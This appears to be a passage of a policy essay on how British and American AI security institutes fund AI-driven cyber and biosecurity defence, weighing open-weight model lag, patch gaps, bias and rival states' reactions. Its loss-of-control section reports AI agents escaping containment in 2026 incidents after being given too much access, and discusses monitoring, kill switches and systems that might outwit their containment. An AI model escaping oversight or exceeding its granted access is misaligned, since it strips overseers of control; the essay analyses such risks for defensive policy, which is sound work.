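| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detect biological threats and develop medical countermeasures |
| AISI | £120 million extra | Test new systems and develop technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve national cyber defence |

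These add up to £415 million, though HM Treasury did not say whether they include any of the £115 million. If AISI's extra money is on top of its existing £240 million and covers the same four years, its average annual budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million.

The best evidence that this approach works comes from two pilots, which the Cabinet Office credits with helping to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one of the pilots, in which teams from nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to search the government's public code and made 407 findings. Some were already known and covered by other protections, but others were new and critical. One flaw would have let an outsider run code on a machine used for an important digital service by posting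 a specially written comment. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

The models' tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That is cheap, but it excludes staff time, which was the bottleneck. The models produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and every genuine flaw still had to go through the usual repair process.

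The government's monitoring service has also helped cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Narayan, quoted in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). An attacker who learns of a flaw on the day the government does would have 84% less time to use it.

Cyber Shield is meant to do this on a national scale. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reported its launch in July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the plan includes automatically scanning important British networks and rapidly blocking malicious websites. The NCSC admits that it faces "significant delivery challenges". Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* adds that Cyber Shield would use both "red" agents,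 which play the attacker, and "blue" agents, which defend. The organisations that own the agents would control them.

Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse told SecurityWeek that organisations today are mostly breached because they fail at basics such as access control and patching, and rarely because of sophisticated AI attacks. The NCSC said in July that it had not yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems. But an agent can help with the basics by scanning for unpatched software every night. The government also launched a pledge that week in which about 60 companies promised to meet basic security standards. Jepson's objection is a good reason to fund both agents and basic security, and to worry if the money for agents comes out of the budget for simple repairs.

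On the biological side, the money will pay for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, among other things. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes an independent non-profit that will help the health, animal disease and defence science agencies detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The lab will not be part of AISI. This seems a sensible division of work, since AISI can report that models have become better at biology without running a vaccine programme.

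### Thirty days and six months

How much time defenders have depends on when they get access to a model. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government gets early access for up to 30 days. A bank that qualifies as a trusted partner gets the model afterwards, and a small hospital may have to wait for the public release.

Defenders get most of their time from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had reached the level of the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That lag is six or seven times as long as the government's 30 days. Until an open model catches up, an attacker who wants the newest capability has to get past a company's safeguards and avoid an account ban. Afterwards, the attacker can download a model,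 remove its safeguards and use it where no one can monitor it.

Early access to a closed model adds to the time defenders have before an open model matches it. Suppose the government gets a closed model on 1 January, a bank gets it on 31 January, and everyone else, including hospitals, gets it on 1 March. If an open model matches it on 1 September, the government will have had eight months to prepare, the bank seven and hospitals six.

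Other estimates of the lag vary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared models on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, then the best open model, was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attacks. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag of a newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days on 3 December, but it measured general ability, where models can be much closer than on cyber.

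AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reported that Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, and anyone could download Kimi from November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. But an ability that worried governments in the spring is now available without safeguards.

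This also helps to judge whether limiting access to Mythos was worthwhile. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already made the question irrelevant. AISI's July tests suggest that this was premature, since GLM-5.2 matched only the closed models of the previous winter. By November the argument was much stronger. Limiting access seems to have given defenders about five more months, which helped only those who used the time to repair their systems.

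Cost matters as well as capability. In AISI's July tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5.

The government's hackathons and AISI's research both suggest that many models near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code, provided that skilled people break the work into suitable steps. Defenders who don't get early access, such as a small hospital's software supplier, can therefore start now with a model they already have, although attackers can do the same.

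### What the institutes gain

A focus on security has probably helped the institutes survive changes of government. In Britain, a Conservative prime minister founded AISI, and a Labour government kept it, narrowed its scope and gave it more money. In the United States, Trump kept CAISI, with a list of tasks heavy on national security. We can't know how an institute that insisted on studying bias would have fared, but Lutnick complained about censorship when he renamed the American institute, so he would probably have been hostile to one.

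The narrower scope also makes it easier for an institute to refuse work. AISI has about a hundred technical staff, which is a large team for testing cyber and biological risks but a very small one for studying all the ways AI might affect a country.

Companies have commercial reasons to help with defence, since no firm wants its model to cause an epidemic. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, computing power and other support, twice what the government is giving it. This support costs the companies less than the figure suggests, because a credit costs less to provide than its list price. A lab that gets so much from two suppliers will also find it hard to leave them, but that dependence would be far more worrying in a body that had to judge whether the suppliers' models were safe.

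Security findings also have an obvious audience. If an institute warns that models can now break into a certain kind of server, the people who run those servers want to know and can act on it. A finding that models slightly favour some job applicants may be just as important, but it's much less clear who should receive it.

### Bias and jobs

A model could pass all of AISI's security tests and still rank two otherwise identical CVs differently because of the applicants' names. If a thousand employers use the model, this bias may harm more people than many cyber-attacks do. An institute limited to security has no reason to test for it.

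The best reply is that other public bodies already deal with these harms. Britain's equality and data protection regulators have legal powers that AISI lacks. The Treasury has promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs. The government press release *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* also mentions an AI Economics Institute, which ministers want to open to cooperation with other G7 countries.

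The reply is fairly convincing about jobs. Economists don't need to test an unreleased model to study employment, though AISI's data on the length of tasks models can complete would help them. The reply is less convincing about bias, because the equality regulator can usually examine a model only after employers have started using it. AISI could narrow this gap by running a few tests written by other regulators before a model's release and sending them the results. This would take AISI's staff days rather than months, because the regulators would do the analysis.

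### Loss of control

An AI system that escapes human control fits awkwardly into a security body's work because the fault may lie in how the developer trained the model. There may be no enemy to deter and no flaw in the victim's software to patch.

But the incidents of summer 2026 looked much like ordinary security failures. Narayan told Parliament that existing best practice, along with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. Agents got out because people gave them too much access and watched them too little. Zelikow and colleagues counted loss of control as one of the two main threats in 2024, and the government now plans to consider it as part of its cyber security bill. Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta, whom Muncaster quotes, wants the bill to cover kill switches too. A defensive body can test for loss of control, teach companies to contain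 their agents and help when an agent gets loose.

This reply works for agents like today's, which defenders can contain with known methods. It is weaker for a system that understands its containment better than the people who built it. AISI's directors warned in their November letter that current safety techniques could fail on such a system. If they do, the remedy is to change the training or stop it, which a body that can't restrict development can only recommend.

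Loss of control fits reasonably well within a security-only scope, as long as the mandate names it. But if the mandate mentions only "misuse" or "adversaries", an institute could end up studying how criminals use AI agents while ignoring what the agents do on their own. The lack of power to restrict models is a harder problem than fitting loss of control into the scope.

### Attackers learn too

Work on defence can also help attackers. When a software maker publishes a fix, the change reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who has not yet installed the update is exposed. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A government that used AI to find a thousand flaws, and then published the fixes slowly and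 carelessly, could leave its hospitals less secure.

Defenders can respond by shortening the gap. A maker can often keep the details of a fix private until the update is ready, then install it automatically. Leaving flaws alone is also risky, because attackers with similar models will find many of them anyway. Cutting repair time from 50 days to eight is therefore at least as valuable as finding more flaws.

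Faster patching has limits, though. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026, called "Black October", that strained emergency responders. To him this looks like the system working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He may be right, but if a clearinghouse sends out more urgent patches than hospitals can install, the backlog moves to the hospitals.

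Near-complete repairs protect much better than partial ones. Suppose an attacker finds ten flaws in a hospital's software, and the hospital has already fixed 90% of the flaws in it. If the attacker's ten are a random sample, there is a 65% chance that at least one still works. If the hospital has fixed 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. In practice, attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws first, which helps the defenders.

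The deliberately dangerous models that Zelikow and colleagues want built carry the largest risk of this kind. Anyone who stole one would have a weapon without having to build it. Zelikow and colleagues recognise this and want strict safety and security rules, with levels of protection that companies probably can't reach without government help. The vaccine comparison supports such research, but pathogens have escaped from laboratories. After AISI's agents reached strangers on the internet in July 2026, a government should want strong evidence that a specific countermeasure depends on such a model before it lets anyone train one. An existing model with its safeguards removed will often be enough.

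### Will rivals believe it?

A security dilemma arises when one state's attempts to protect itself make another feel threatened, so that the second arms too and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI for cyber security may meet both conditions. A model that finds flaws in British power stations will also find them in Chinese power stations that run the same software.

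A rival can have reason to arm itself without being certain that a programme is offensive. Suppose it expects to lose 100 units of value if an attack catches it unprepared, and it could prevent this loss by giving up 10 units to arm itself. It will arm if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. Few governments could persuade a suspicious rival that the chance is lower than that just by calling their programme defensive, especially if the programme trains models to do terrible harm.

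A defensive agenda can also become an argument for faster development. Zelikow and colleagues write that governments will depend on the most advanced models private companies can build, and that the public therefore has an interest in helping those companies grow. They leave open whether governments should push for AI that exceeds human abilities. But a rival who sees a government supporting its AI companies for defence will probably expect to fall behind, and may speed up.

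The best reply is to choose defences that also protect the rival, or at least can't hurt it. Every time the clearinghouse gets a flaw fixed in widely used software, American spies lose a way into foreign computers. Foreign governments can see the fix, though this won't remove all suspicion because they can't see the flaws the NSA has kept. Detecting outbreaks earlier also protects everyone and threatens almost nobody.

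Zelikow and colleagues also propose keeping the most sensitive work to a small group of allies, while a wider group that could include China discusses common problems of AI safety. A civilian institute could probably do this more easily than the NSA, provided it can show that it doesn't supply the people who attack.

### When defence is too slow

Some threats grow faster than anyone can build a defence. Suppose a new disease doubles its cases every five days and a vaccine takes 100 days. If nothing else slowed the spread, cases would double 20 times before the vaccine was ready, a roughly million-fold increase. If better detection let work on the vaccine start ten days earlier, there would be a quarter as many cases when it arrived, but that would still be a catastrophe. It would be far better if nobody could get a model that helped make the disease.

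Open-weight models raise the same problem, because a developer can't recall them. The last chance to prevent misuse is before release, and that requires restricting the developer. Even Zelikow and colleagues, who want threat assessors to stay out of regulation, argue for a presumption against releasing the parameters of frontier models without an independent evaluation, and somebody would have to enforce that presumption.

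Restriction also has limits. GLM and Kimi both come from Chinese companies, and British law cannot stop people abroad from downloading them. Narayan warned in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that open models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". Zelikow and colleagues concede that restrictions can reduce the spread of dangerous models but not prevent it. A country therefore needs defences whether or not it also restricts development.

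A government can keep its institute purely defensive and still restrict models through another agency. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that governments prepare a "playbook" of options for the approach of recursive self-improvement, including extraordinary measures to secure the most advanced models. For that to work, the institute has to be able to report that defences won't be ready in time. For each serious threat, its mandate should require it to compare the date it expects attackers to have the capability with the date the responsible agencies expect to have a defence. If attackers are expected to get there first, ministers need to know, even though the institute has no power to close the gap.
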